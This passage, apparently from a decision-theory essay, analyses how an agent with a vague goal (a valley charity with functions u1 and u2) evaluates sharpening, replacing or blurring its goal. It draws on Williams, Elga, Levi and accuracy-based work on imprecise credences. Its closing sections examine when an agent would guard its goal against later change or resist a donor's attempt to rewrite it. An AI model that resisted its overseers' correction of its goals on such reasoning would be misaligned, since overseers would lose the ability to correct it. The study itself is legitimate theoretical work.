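A successor that maximised the equal-weight average would choose C, and so would a successor with the evenness goal. The valley therefore ends up the same, even though adopting the average is a sharpening and adopting the evenness goal is a replacement. No member can rank the replacement below that sharpening, because self-endorsement, like the rest of the argument, depends only on what successors do.

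The two goals are still different. The equal-weight average would give a fifth plan worth 9 on u1 and 4 on u2 a value of 6.5 and prefer it to C, while evenness would give it 4 and still prefer C. Evenness is also not a weighted average of u1 and u2 with some other weights, because it gives a coin toss between A and B a value of 0, and every weighted average gives it a positive value.

The equal-weight average's ranking of the plans depends on the common scale that we stipulated for u1 and u2, but the set of rankings given by all the averages does not. If we multiply every value of u2 by 10, the equal-weight average ranks plan B first. But the average that gives 10/11 of the weight to u1 and 1/11 to the enlarged u2 then ranks the plans just as the old equal-weight average did. Changing the scale changes only which weights produce which ranking. It also doesn't affect whether a lottery beats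 C on both functions.

An outside goal can also lead to the same choice as a member when the set contains no averages. For example, the orchid-counting function's successor chooses plan A. A revenue-seeking successor would also dig the ponds of plan A if the law forbade quarries and the ponds drew the most paying visitors, and u1 would then rank replacement by the revenue goal equal to being sharpened to u1. So the claim that every member rejects an outside goal is false in general, even on the weaker reading in which each member need only prefer something else.

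### Whether compromises are members

Levi thought that weighted averages of admissible functions are admissible too. Seidenfeld (2019), in *Isaac Levi*, recalls a 2005 talk in which Levi defended this property, called convexity, for sets of utilities as well as sets of probabilities. Levi said that somebody whose values conflict should "avoid ruling out as impermissible any potential resolution of the conflict". A weighted average of two conflicting values is one such resolution, so an agent that hasn't settled the conflict should leave every average open. He saw this as the permissive view because it rules out as few resolutions as possible.

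Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also appeal to permissiveness, but they use it to reject the convexity requirement. Their main example is an agent who is sure that two events are independent but unsure how likely either is. Suppose one admissible function gives each event a probability of 0.2 and another gives each 0.8. The probability that both happen is then 0.04 on the first function and 0.64 on the second. The equal average of the two functions gives each event a probability of 0.5 but gives their joint occurrence 0.34, not the 0.25 that independence requires. On this average, news of one event is evidence about the other, which the agent had ruled out. A convex set would have to include the average, so it would make information about one event worth having for a bet on the other alone.

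Seidenfeld and colleagues also prove that any two different sets of probabilities permit different choices from some finite menu. So a set that changes when averages of its members are added represents a different state of mind from the enlarged set. Levi replied in his talk that being able to tell the sets apart does not count against requiring convexity. That seems right, but it does not answer the example of the independent events.

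Williams rejects the requirement for vagueness in particular, where he calls it "utterly ad hoc". In his Cabinet case, for example, Omega either is Alpha or isn't on each way of making "same person" precise. Averaging the two resulting utility functions would treat Omega's riches as half Alpha's own, which no precise reading does. Williams accepts the practical consequences. If it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive, doctors may give an excellent but expensive treatment or none at all. They may not give a cheap, mediocre one, because it isn't the best choice for either a living patient or a dead one. If they were merely uncertain whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could easily be the sensible hedge.

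Williams is just as strict about coin tosses. In one variant of the Cabinet, Alpha can let a coin decide whether he invests, and gets a bonus worth 1 for doing so. The toss is worth 56 if Omega is Alpha and −94 if he isn't. Investing still ranks higher in the first case and refusing in the second, so Williams's model forbids the toss. The toss between the valley's sharpenings is also forbidden on the two-member set, because neither function ranks it first. Both functions do rank it above evenness at 4, which is enough to rule out evenness. On the convex set, the equal-weight average ranks the toss level with the two sharpenings, so E-admissibility permits it.

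Levi and Williams may both be right about the cases they had in mind. Suppose a trust has to "restore the river to its old course", and the river has had two old courses. One precisification measures closeness to the first course and the other closeness to the second. A channel dug halfway between them might score 6 on both, and an equal-weight average would rank it first. But water never ran there and digging it would restore nothing, so averaging changes the goal. If the founders of a charity plainly cared about both species and undisturbed land and never fixed a rate of exchange, they left the averages open, and it would be strange to admit only the two extremes. Convexity therefore seems to be a feature of some vague goals, not a demand of rationality. Levi's argument concerns conflicts of value that the agent has yet to resolve. It has little force in the river case, because the wording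 of the goal already excludes the halfway channel, and the trust can reject it without resolving any conflict too early.

The dispute doesn't affect unanimous preferences, because if u1 and u2 both rank one option above another, every weighted average of them does too. On either view, all members prefer the toss to evenness at 4, and there is no lottery over A and B that they all prefer to evenness at 6. The dispute does affect the verdict of E-admissibility at 6. The rule forbids the trustees to adopt evenness if u1 and u2 are the only members, but permits it if the averages are included, because the equal-weight average ranks plan C first.

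The ban in the two-member case is odd because what the trustees should have done instead depends on whether we use u1 or u2, and no sharpening or lottery over sharpenings would have been better on both.

### The corrected claim

For a convex and closed set, exactly one of two things is true of an outside goal w. Either

some u in U has u(x_w) ≥ u(y) for every within-set sharpening y,

or

some lottery L over within-set sharpenings has u(L) > u(x_w) for every u in U.

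In the first case, at least one admissible function ranks what a successor with goal w does as high as anything a within-set successor would do. All the members reject the replacement in favour of the same alternative only in the second case. This needs one amendment for a finite set without averages, such as the charity's, where the averages are used only in the calculation. A lottery over the sharpenings to u1 and u2 beats the replacement on both functions if and only if every weighted average of u1 and u2 ranks at least one of those two sharpenings above the replacement.

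In both halves of the claim, what w values matters only through x_w, and so through what its successor would do with the plans on offer. Evenness is the same goal in both versions of the valley, but every member disprefers it in only one of them, because plan C got better.

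## How sharpening and replacement compare with staying vague

The trustees can also leave the charity's goal vague. Self-endorsement implies that no member of the set ranks a vague successor above its own maximiser, but it doesn't imply that any change of goal does better than no change on both u1 and u2. Whether one does depends on what the charity would do if its goal stayed vague.

If the agent would toss a fair coin between plans A and B while its goal stays vague, the comparison is the same as under the status-quo rule. Neither sharpening is better than the toss on both functions, but replacing the goal with evenness is better on both when plan C is worth 6. A replacement is then the only change of goal that counts as an improvement on every member.

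The vaguer the goal, the less an outside goal must be worth on each member to be a unanimous improvement on staying vague. Suppose the set has n members, each of which assigns 10 to its own top-ranked plan and 0 to the top-ranked plans of the others, and the charity picks one of these n plans at random. Staying vague is then worth 10/n on every member, so a compromise must be worth more than 5 on each member if there are two, but only more than 0.1 if there are a hundred. With a hundred members, each sharpening is still worth 10 on one member and 0 on the other ninety-nine, so no sharpening is a unanimous improvement.

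### What the vague charity would do

The fair coin is only one possibility. The table compares three changes of goal with four things the charity might do if its goal stayed vague.

| If the goal stays vague, the charity will | Value on u1 and u2 | Sharpening to u1 is | Evenness at 4 is | Evenness at 6 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| argue until somebody else opens the quarry | −2 and −2 | better on both | better on both | better on both |
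| toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 and 5 | better on u1 only | worse on both | better on both |
| toss a coin that picks A 70% of the time | 7 and 3 | better on u1 only | better on u2 only | better on u2 only |
| carry out plan A | 10 and 0 | equal on both | better on u2 only | better on u2 only |

In the first row, even a sharpening is a unanimous improvement, because u2 prefers plan A to the quarry. In the last row, the trustees keep the vague goal but have a firm plan to act on u1, so sharpening to u1 gains nothing and u1 no longer favors switching to evenness. The trustees could also keep the vague goal and carry out plan C themselves, and then evenness would have no advantage on either function. Evenness beat the coin toss because a successor with that goal would choose a better plan, but an agent with a vague goal can choose that plan too.

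Planning doesn't end the disagreement between the members. Compared with the coin toss, a firm plan to carry out A raises the value on u1 from 5 to 10 and lowers it on u2 from 5 to 0, as sharpening does. A plan to carry out C is worth 6 on both functions, which is better than the toss. But trustees who can commit to C can also commit to A or B, so E-admissibility forbids C and maximality permits it, as with evenness.

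### Elga's delay puzzle

An agent with a vague goal can have a reason to refuse free money if it knows that it will choose at random later. Williams discusses such a puzzle, which the philosopher Adam Elga raised in comments on an earlier version of Williams's paper. Alpha, who is about to enter the Cabinet, can invest now, refuse now, or wait five minutes. If he waits, he collects a few dollars, worth 1 on his utility scale, and must then either invest or refuse.

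Alpha knows he will choose at random between investing and refusing, with equal chances. If Omega is Alpha, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56. If Omega is somebody else, waiting is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94.

| Option | Value if Omega is Alpha | Value if Omega is somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse now | 10 | −90 |
| Delay | 56 | −94 |

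On the first reading Alpha should invest now, and on the second he should refuse now. Delaying is not the best option on either reading, so E-admissibility forbids it. Yet whichever choice he would make now, he could make it in five minutes instead and be better off by 1. Williams thinks that Alpha should obviously delay, and that a theory that forbids this needs repair.

The donor's grant for charities that keep their founding goal has the same effect in the valley. If the trustees take the grant and then toss a coin, they get 6 on each function, which is less than each function assigns to being sharpened to itself at once. But taking the grant with a firm plan to act on u1 still scores higher on both functions than sharpening to u1.

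### Williams's remedies

One remedy is to let Alpha choose a plan that includes his later decision. Delaying and then investing is worth 101 on the first reading and −99 on the second, while delaying and then refusing is worth 11 and −89. On the first reading, the best plan is now to delay and then invest, and on the second it is to delay and then refuse, so he should delay on either reading.

Williams thinks this may be the right answer to the simple puzzle, but it doesn't cover every version. Suppose that delaying gives Alpha only a chance of a much better offer, and that whether he gets it depends on some remote event, such as a vote at the United Nations. He could apply the same remedy only if he had a plan for that event and for every other event that might affect his options, and nobody can make such plans. Williams compares telling an ordinary person to adopt such a plan to telling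 a bad darts player to hit the bullseye from twenty metres.

His second remedy needs less foresight. The agent keeps a list of members, which at first includes the whole set. Whenever the agent acts, it removes the members that don't recommend the action, and from then on it acts only on those that remain.

Williams designed the record for a different problem, in which the broker comes back after Alpha has invested and offers to cancel the deal for half the money. The refund would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5, and nobody would get rich. Accepting is worth 5 if Omega is Alpha and −95 if not, while keeping the investment is worth 100 or −100. Keeping the investment is therefore better if Omega is Alpha, and the refund is better if not. But if Alpha invests and then takes the refund, he ends up 5 worse off on both readings than if he had refused at the start. If he chose at random each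 time, this would happen in a quarter of cases. The record prevents it, because investing rules out the reading on which Omega is somebody else, which is the only one on which the refund is better.

The record doesn't change the overall chance of each choice. Suppose an agent with ten equally weighted members will receive two offers. Accepting only the first is best under three members, accepting only the second is best under two, and refusing both is best under five. The agent accepts the first offer with probability 0.3. If it does, only the first three members remain, so it refuses the second. If it refuses the first offer, seven members remain. Accepting the second is best under two of them, so it accepts with probability 2/7. The overall chance that it accepts the second offer is 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2, the same as if it had used all ten members to decide on that offer. Without a record, it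 would choose at random from all ten members each time and accept both offers in 6% of cases, although accepting both isn't best under any member.

Williams also tests the record on the row of patches from red to orange, which has 100 possible cutoffs. Somebody who has called the first 90 borderline patches red has ruled out 90 cutoffs, and the next patch is also red on nine of the remaining ten. This explains why people who go through the row in order feel strong pressure to keep saying "red". But when they finally say "not red", they often go back and change their verdict on the last few patches, which the record doesn't allow. Williams admits that his model doesn't easily account for this.

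To solve the delay puzzle with the record, he lets each member recommend a complete plan for every situation that could arise. An action is permissible if it belongs to at least one plan that hasn't been ruled out. All the best plans begin with delaying, so Alpha should delay, and he doesn't have to work out the rest of any plan. The drawback is that the explanation of Alpha's action refers to a vast plan he has never thought about, whereas we usually explain what people do by what they currently believe and want.

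The same result follows if we assume, on each reading, that Alpha will later make the choice that is best on that reading. Delaying is then worth 100 + 1 = 101 on the first reading and −90 + 1 = −89 on the second, which makes it the best option on both. Williams considers this assumption ad hoc without further justification, since Alpha knows that he is equally likely to make either choice.

### Making up one's mind

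The justification in Williams's most ambitious remedy is that agents who plan ahead normally assume they will remain rational. On the first reading, rationality will require Alpha to invest after the delay, so if he assumes he will be rational, he should be certain that he will invest. On the second reading, he should be just as certain that he will refuse. Both readings therefore favour delaying.

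When Alpha finally invests, he must also give up the reading on which investing was wrong, or he could no longer think of himself as rational. On this view he makes up his mind that he is Omega, though he has no grounds for it, and his beliefs become more precise, rather than his merely keeping a record. Williams finds this idea attractive but controversial and doesn't want the rest of his theory to depend on it.

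In the charity example, making up one's mind is a form of sharpening that happens when the trustees choose a plan. It also changes the value of staying vague. If we calculate that value on each function by assuming that the trustees will later choose the plan that function ranks highest, staying vague is worth 10 on both u1 and u2. Evenness, at 6, would then be worse than staying vague on both functions, instead of better.

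That seems too generous to staying vague. If the trustees settle such questions at random, plan A will go ahead about half the time, so anyone betting on it should give it a probability of 0.5. Williams replies that the assumption of rationality gives the agent information about how its random choice will turn out, and that an agent with such information needn't be guided by known chances. But a trustee deciding whether to adopt evenness needs to know which plan the charity would actually carry out. The assumption implies opposite answers on u1 and u2, so the value of 5 on each function is a better forecast.

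Another odd consequence is that two options can differ in value even though they lead to the same results with the same chances. Suppose Alpha can either wait and then choose at random, or toss a coin now and let it decide for him, with the same bonus. Waiting is worth more than the toss on both readings (101 against 56 on one, −89 against −94 on the other). Williams admits that this is puzzling, but points out that the options can differ later on. If Alpha chooses to invest, he has taken a side and will turn down the broker's refund, whereas if the coin makes him invest, he has remained neutral and may still accept it.

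### Whether an agent should keep to its plan

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents don't have imprecise probabilities. His main argument is that many rules for imprecise probabilities let an agent refuse both of the bets that together guarantee $5.

The charity could face a similar pair of offers. Suppose one project would lower u1 by 10 and raise u2 by 15, and a second would raise u1 by 15 and lower u2 by 10. The trustees know that both offers are coming, one after the other. They may refuse the first because of u1 and the second because of u2. They then gain nothing, although accepting both would have raised each function by 5. A charity whose goal was just u1, or just u2, would have accepted one of the projects. Elga's argument therefore seems to support sharpening, whichever member the trustees choose.

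An agent could avoid the loss by following a strict rule, such as always acting on the midpoint of its range of probabilities. Elga objects that this makes the imprecision pointless. If the evidence is too thin to single out one probability between 10% and 80%, it would be strange for it to fix the price of a $100 bet at exactly $45. Trustees who always acted on the equal-weight average of u1 and u2 would likewise have a vague goal in name only. In the valley, they would carry out plan C whenever it was worth more than 5, as would a successor with that precise goal.

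Elga also considers a proposal on which acting makes the agent's probabilities more precise, much as Alpha makes up his mind. He objects that it requires a change of opinion without new evidence. Someone unsure about the weather would become confident that it will rain by choosing to wear a rain poncho, or that it won't by choosing a suede jacket. This objection is strong for beliefs about the weather, since the choice of clothes is no guide to whether it will rain. It is weaker for a vague goal, because there is no fact about which member is correct that the trustees could get wrong. But a charity that narrows its goal in this way has sharpened it, so the proposal doesn't show how to stay vague.

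The agent could instead make a plan and leave its beliefs unchanged. Elga asks why it should then keep to the plan, since refusing the first bet doesn't change what the second is worth. To him, a rule against breaking plans seems no better supported than a rule against breaking mirrors, unless breaking a plan bothers the agent. Resolute choice theorists answer that people who keep to their plans satisfy their own desires better than people who don't.

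The trustees can see what sharpening could add to a plan without settling that dispute. Suppose they plan to carry out A, but there is a 20% chance that they will reconsider on the day and choose B. The plan is then worth 8 on u1 and 2 on u2. Sharpening to u1 is still worth 10 and 0, so sharpening is better on u1 and the unreliable plan is better on u2. Evenness, worth 6 on each, is better than the plan on both only if the chance of a switch is between 40% and 60%, which makes the plan close to a coin toss.

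Changing course can also turn out worse than either choice would have by itself. The philosopher John Broome discusses someone who must choose between a career in the army and one in the church, when neither is better than the other. Suppose this person turns down a good position in the army, enters the church, and later leaves it for a worse position in the army. Each choice seems acceptable, but the person ends up worse off than if they had joined the army at the start. The trustees could make the same mistake by digging the ponds of plan A, then filling them in and forbidding all further work. If the damage left the valley worth −1 on u1 and 8 on u2, the result would be worse on both functions than choosing plan B at the start. A sharpened charity would not do this, and neither would one that kept Williams's record.

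Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue from such losses that an agent with gaps in its preferences has reason to fill them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto with a suitable probability, they will have anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. When both vetoes go, the combined ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Neither man has this ranking, but an equal-weight average of their utilities produces it. The change therefore counts as a sharpening if the set of admissible precisifications includes such averages, and as a replacement if it doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell add that their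 argument isn't fully rigorous, and it can fail if the two men expect different offers. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, shows that an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid any sequence of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off, by choosing among whole plans and passing over those that another acceptable plan would have beaten earlier. A commenter on the paper objects that this merely moves the loss of freedom to the first moment. That fairly describes any firm plan, but the agent's goal can remain vague even if the plan leaves it only one course of action.

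### Acting on one member for a while

Under Williams's record, an agent may never return to a member of its set it has struck off. The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks agents may change their minds more freely. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, sets out her rule for probabilities: an agent may act on a member only if the agent rationally identifies with that member at the time. This is more restrictive than a liberal rule, which would let an agent act on any member at any time.

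In Moss's example, your elderly mother must move in with either you or your sister, who lives in a distant city. You can't tell where she would be happier, but after agonising you conclude that she would be happier with you. A friend offers you 5,000 air miles for five bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the buses. The next morning you have second thoughts and expect her to live with your sister. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you will need the miles for visits. If you had accepted both offers, you would have gained a bus ticket. Moss thinks both refusals were rational, even if you knew both offers were coming, because people may change their minds about such a question without new evidence. On Williams's record, the first refusal would have struck off the probabilities that favour your sister's home, and you would have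 had to accept the second offer.

It doesn't follow that somebody may refuse both of Elga's bets within a minute. Moss thinks people usually can't switch that fast from identifying with one probability to identifying with another. Lennertz is less sure that this is impossible, but holds that it would be irrational, because somebody who kept switching would be too divided to deliberate or act. On either account, how quickly the trustees may change course depends partly on their psychology, not just on the members of the set and the values those members assign.

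Moss leaves open what identification is. Lennertz argues that it is a kind of acceptance, which means taking something for granted for a particular purpose. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that a client is innocent without believing it, and a builder with a range of estimates for each cost may accept the highest ones when planning the budget. Acceptance can vary between situations, and both evidence and practical needs can influence it. Someone whose probability for rain runs from 10% to 80% can accept a precise figure when deciding what to wear without becoming any less unsure about the rain.

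By the same reasoning, the trustees can identify with u1 for this year's work, accepting it as the measure of success, without changing the charity's goal. They then act on a single member for the year, as a sharpened charity would, but their goal still allows them to identify with u2 next year. If they had sharpened the goal to u1, moving to u2 would be another change of goal, and a worse option by u1. This difference matters only if the trustees face further choices. If they choose one plan and never revisit it, identifying with u1 and being sharpened to u1 have the same value on every member.

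Moss would probably not draw the line there. She considers the objection that an agent who identifies with one probability after another may simply have one precise probability after another, and calls this a distinction without a difference. Lennertz disagrees, because on his account the imprecise state remains throughout and continues to limit what the agent may accept. He seems to be right, at least about goals. A charity whose precise goal was u1 would need a reason, by the standard of u1, to exchange it for u2, whereas a charity that had merely identified with u1 while keeping its vague goal would not.

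A person can also accept a figure or goal from outside the set. Lennertz gives the example of someone who puts the chance that their keys are in the office at between 1% and 5%, but whose partner will help search only if they both assume a 25% chance. It can be rational to accept that figure for the search. Similarly, if a funder scored every application by evenness, the trustees might use that measure to prepare their bid without adopting it as their goal, and go back to the charity's own goal once they had the money.

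This distinction is harder to maintain when the trustees are deciding whether to rewrite the goal itself. If they identify with u1 for that decision too, they will judge every possible successor goal by u1, and sharpening to u1 will rank first unless some available option ranks higher. They can avoid this by accepting u1 only for choosing a plan, and returning to the whole set of admissible precisifications when somebody proposes to amend the constitution.

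## What happens over a series of changes, and when the agent would resist one

A charity that amends its constitution several times may end up with one it would have refused to adopt in a single step. Philosophers have studied a close parallel for beliefs, asking when a person may move between having one precise probability for a claim and having a range of probabilities, without new evidence. The precise probability corresponds to a charity that follows u1, and the range to a charity with a vague goal.

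### Precise beliefs recommend themselves

An accuracy score measures how far a belief is from the truth. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster who gives rain a probability of q by (1 − q)² if it rains and by q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected penalty for announcing q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q equals p. Someone whose real probability is 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.4, 0.25 for announcing 0.5 and 0.49 for announcing 0.9.

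A score with this property is strictly proper. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, writes that such scores interest people because they reward honest forecasting and because a rational person who values accuracy in this way never expects other probabilities for the same claims to do better than their own. The second property resembles self-endorsement, except that strict propriety excludes ties and not every score meets it.

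The result also depends on which alternatives are compared. Pérez Carballo shows that under the Brier score, forecasters who can choose which questions to answer expect to do better by keeping only those whose answers they are certain of. Similarly, u1 ranks its own maximiser first among successors, but sometimes ranks another option open to the trustees higher.

### Widening and narrowing a belief

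Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, ask whether a concern for accuracy rules out changing one's beliefs without new evidence. A person dilates by moving from a precise probability function p to a set M that contains it, and contracts by moving from M to p. They conclude that dilating is irrational and contracting is not. For goals, dilating corresponds to blurring and contracting to sharpening.

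They judge beliefs by the guesses those beliefs permit, an approach Horowitz had developed for precise beliefs. A person must pick one of several answers, and may not pick one if they are more confident in another. For someone with a set of probability functions, being more confident in one answer than another means that every function in the set gives it a higher probability, so the rule is maximality applied to guesses. Someone whose probability for rain runs from 0.4 to 0.6 may guess either that it will rain or that it won't. If they must choose between rain and an event with a probability of 0.2, they must guess rain.

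Suppose someone's probability for rain is exactly 0.4, and they have to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. They must guess heads. If they first widened their probability to a range from 0.3 to 0.7, they could guess either. But at 0.4 they regard rain as the worse guess, so they have a reason not to widen it.

The same reasoning covers every case of dilating. M forbids a guess only if all its members rank the same alternative higher. Since p is a member, M permits every guess that p permits. M also permits some guess that p forbids. For example, if p gives rain a probability of 0.4 and another member gives it 0.5, and the choice is between rain and a coin that lands heads 45% of the time, then p permits only heads, while M permits both. The only guesses someone gains by moving from p to M are therefore ones that p ranks lower.

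The argument that contracting is permissible uses the same facts. A person in state M has an accuracy-based reason not to move to p only if they think they would be more likely to answer some question correctly by staying in M. Every member of M, including p, would have to agree on this. But p never ranks a guess that only M permits above the guesses p itself permits, so the members can't all agree. A person in state M therefore has no accuracy-based objection to contracting, though this doesn't show that contracting makes anyone more accurate.

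Builes and colleagues compare the two states to two friends planning an evening. Anything-Goes would enjoy almost any activity, while Picky enjoys cereal, baseball and little else. Anything-Goes can happily let Picky decide, but Picky has good reason not to let Anything-Goes decide.

### Delia and the restaurants

If people were permitted both to widen and to narrow the range of probabilities they assign to a claim, they could believe whatever they liked. Delia's evidence supports a probability of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets, but she would enjoy being confident that there is. She knows that she can't jump from 0.1 to 0.9, so she widens 0.1 to the full range from 0 to 1, and then narrows that range to 0.9.

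One natural way of scoring sets of probabilities permits both steps. It gives a set the scores of all its members, and counts one state as less accurate than another only if every score of the first is lower than every score of the second. A set that contains p therefore never counts as more or less accurate than p, because p's own score is among the set's scores. Builes and colleagues call this result "preposterous", and Delia can't take the first step under their own framework. One could instead keep the scores and add a rule against such sequences of changes, but they doubt that anyone could justify the rule.

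Their framework still permits the second step, in which someone who starts with the full range adopts 0.9 for no reason. Many people will find this almost as strange. Builes and colleagues accept it and see a possible benefit: a "superbaby" that entered the world with no evidence could come to trust its senses this way and so avoid scepticism, though it could equally well come to distrust them.

They also consider a practical objection. Suppose one of restaurants A and B is amazing and the other is terrible, you have no idea which is which, and restaurant C is certainly very good. If you are allowed to adopt a high probability that A is the amazing one, you might take a foolish risk by choosing A over C.

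Suppose the amazing restaurant is worth 100, the terrible one 40 and C 72, and your probability that A is the amazing one runs from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.6, A is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, which is more than C, so if you contract to 0.6, you will go to A. Builes and colleagues reply that you were already free to go to A on their preferred kind of decision theory, which forbids an act only if every member of the set forbids it. Contracting to p never makes a new act permissible, because p was already in the set.

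The reply doesn't work for someone who follows gamma-maximin. Before contracting, A and B each have a lowest value of 64, so the rule requires C. Afterwards it requires A. Builes and colleagues accept that such a person would have a practical reason not to contract, but deny that this reason would concern accuracy. They also reject cautious rules of this kind.

### Why a vague belief cannot recommend itself

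Some scoring rules give a forecaster with a precise probability a better expected score for reporting it than for reporting any alternative. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2012) shows that no real-valued scoring rule can do this for forecasters who hold ranges of probabilities.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a version in which an honest report must do at least as well as any other report on every member of the forecaster's set. Suppose that set is M, and p is one of its members. If the score works for this forecaster, reporting M has at least as high an expected score under p as reporting p alone. But the score must also work for a forecaster whose only probability is p, so reporting p alone must have at least as high an expected score under p as reporting M. The two reports therefore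 tie under p. This holds even when M is the full range from 0 to 1, so a forecaster with any precise probability would expect to do just as well by claiming total ignorance. Singh and colleagues show that the score must in fact be the same for all forecasts.

They trace the problem to gaps in the forecaster's preferences. Different reports are best under different members, and the forecaster has no way to choose among them. In their solution, the person using the forecast picks a set of weights at random after the forecaster has reported, acts on the weighted average of the reported probabilities, and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. The forecaster knows only how likely each set of weights is. If every set of weights has some chance of being picked, and a different action is best under each precise probability, the honest report is uniquely best.

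Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a related argument about a coin of unknown bias. Suppose accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and changes smoothly as a precise probability changes. Suppose also that no reasonable state is at least as accurate as another however the coin lands and more accurate on one outcome. As the probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads also rises from 0 to 1. So for any range of probabilities, some precise probability is equally accurate if the coin lands heads. The two must also be equally accurate if it lands tails, because otherwise one would be better in that case and no worse in the other. Every range is therefore matched in accuracy by a precise probability however the coin lands, so accuracy can never require anyone to have the range.

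Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, extend this result to questions with more than two answers, and show that many ranges are certain to be less accurate than some precise alternative. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, respond to the impossibility by proposing a weaker requirement, that a rational person should regard their own state as rational but need not regard it as the only rational one. Under the measures that meet their conditions, a range scores the same as some precise probability within it. If that probability is the midpoint, complete ignorance about a coin scores the same as a confident belief that it is fair. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler don't think this refutes ranges, since the usual case for them rests on the quality of the evidence, not accuracy.

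### How goals differ from beliefs

The same difficulty arises when a vague goal is used to judge whether to stay vague. Staying vague is at least as good as every sharpening on both u1 and u2 only if the vague charity would choose a plan that is best on both, and the valley contains no such plan.

But the case against Delia only partly applies to the charity. Her evidence supports 0.1, so 0.9 is a mistake. The founders' words support u1 no more than u2, and on the supervaluationist view no hidden fact could make either choice mistaken. It is therefore easier to defend arbitrarily sharpening a vague goal than narrowing a vague belief. Builes and colleagues themselves say that preferences may plausibly change for arbitrary reasons. The agent may still find some changes unacceptable, because a charity with the goal u1 evaluates a change by its effect on the number of species.

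A defender of sharpening also cannot set the practical objection aside by appealing to accuracy. Someone who follows gamma-maximin can agree that contracting a belief does no harm to its accuracy, but still refuse to contract it for practical reasons. For goals, there are only practical reasons, so whether rationality requires gamma-maximin matters more for goals than for beliefs.

Finally, the guessing argument requires only that someone with a wider set might guess worse. To compare successors, though, we have to know what a vague charity would do.

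### A replacement in two steps

Suppose the trustees have sharpened the charity's goal to u1, so u2 is now an outside goal. The charity would refuse a direct change to u2, because that would be a replacement. But it could still reach u2 if its goal first became vague again. The table assumes, as before, that a charity with a vague goal tosses a fair coin to choose between plans A and B.

| Change | Value on u1 | Value on u2 | Response of the charity before the change |
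|---|---|---|---|
| From u1 to u2 | falls from 10 to 0 | not consulted | refuses |
| From u1 to the set of both | falls from 10 to 5 | not consulted | refuses |
| From the set of both to u2 | falls from 5 to 0 | rises from 5 to 10 | may accept, under E-admissibility |

The charity would not take the first of the two steps voluntarily, but it could happen by accident. A clerk might lose the amendment, and years later a new board might find only the founders' instruction to "protect the valley's nature". The goal would then be vague again, and E-admissibility would permit the new board to sharpen it to u2, which the old board would have rejected.

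A charity with the goal u1 therefore has a reason to keep copies of the amendment. Not losing the amendment is worth up to 5 on u1 if the charity expects a future board to toss a coin, and up to 10 if it expects the board to sharpen the goal to u2.

Blurring a goal and then sharpening it could lead to any goal. If somebody blurred u1 into a set containing u1 and revenue, the charity could sharpen itself to revenue and open the quarry. Permitting sharpening is safe for the original goal only as long as nothing outside that goal enters the set.

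The trustees might adopt a rule that the charity must never sharpen its goal to a function it has already ruled out. Builes and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such a rule for beliefs, but a charity with the goal u1 has an obvious motive to adopt it. If the goal were later blurred, a board that followed the rule could sharpen it only back to u1. After the blurring, however, u2 is a member again, and breaking the rule is the best option according to u2, so E-admissibility permits the new board to break it. The rule helps only if the old board can bind the new one, or if the new board has some other reason to respect old decisions.

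Gamma-maximin prevents the second step instead of the first. It forbids a board whose set contains both members from sharpening to u2. But if plan C is worth 6, the same rule would require that board to adopt evenness, which a charity with the goal u1 would also have refused.

### Changes that cost nothing, and changes to a goal that is already vague

Blurring lowers the value on u1 only if it changes what the charity does. The function that counts orchids twice also ranks plan A first, so a charity with the goal u1 loses nothing, by its own standard, if it blurs its goal to include that function. It could then sharpen to that function, again without loss. As long as the four plans stay the same and each new function has a single best plan, no series of such lossless changes will move the charity away from plan A. But the charity might later accept a trade of beetles for orchids that it would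 once have declined.

Blurring the goal also does no harm in itself if there is a firm plan to carry out A. The only danger then is what a later board might do with the vague goal.

A goal that is already vague could also be made vaguer. Builes and colleagues leave the corresponding question about beliefs open, because comparing two sets of probabilities raises the problem of how to combine the members' judgments. In the valley, we can work out some examples. Suppose the charity picks at random among the plans ranked first by the functions in its set. If revenue is added to u1 and u2, the charity chooses A, B or the quarry with equal chances. The expected value falls from 5 to (10 + 0 − 2)/3, or about 2.7, on both u1 and u2, so both rank the wider set lower.

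But if the third function is the equal-weight average of u1 and u2, and plan C is worth 6 on both u1 and u2, the charity chooses at random among A, B and C. This is worth (10 + 0 + 6)/3, or about 5.3, on each function, so both members rank the wider set higher. The ban on dilating therefore has no general counterpart for goals that are already vague. Blurring a single function can't improve the result on that function, because its maximiser already does as well as possible. A vague charity that tosses a coin isn't doing as well as possible on either function, so widening the set can improve its result on both.

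### When the charity would resist

Sometimes other people try to change an agent's goal. Suppose a donor goes to court to have the charity's goal rewritten. If the trustees fight the case, they are certain to keep the goal vague, but the legal fees reduce the value by 1 on each function. Since the coin toss is worth 5 on each, resisting is worth 4 on each.

| Change the donor wants | Yielding, on u1 and u2 | Resisting, on u1 and u2 | u1 favours | u2 favours |
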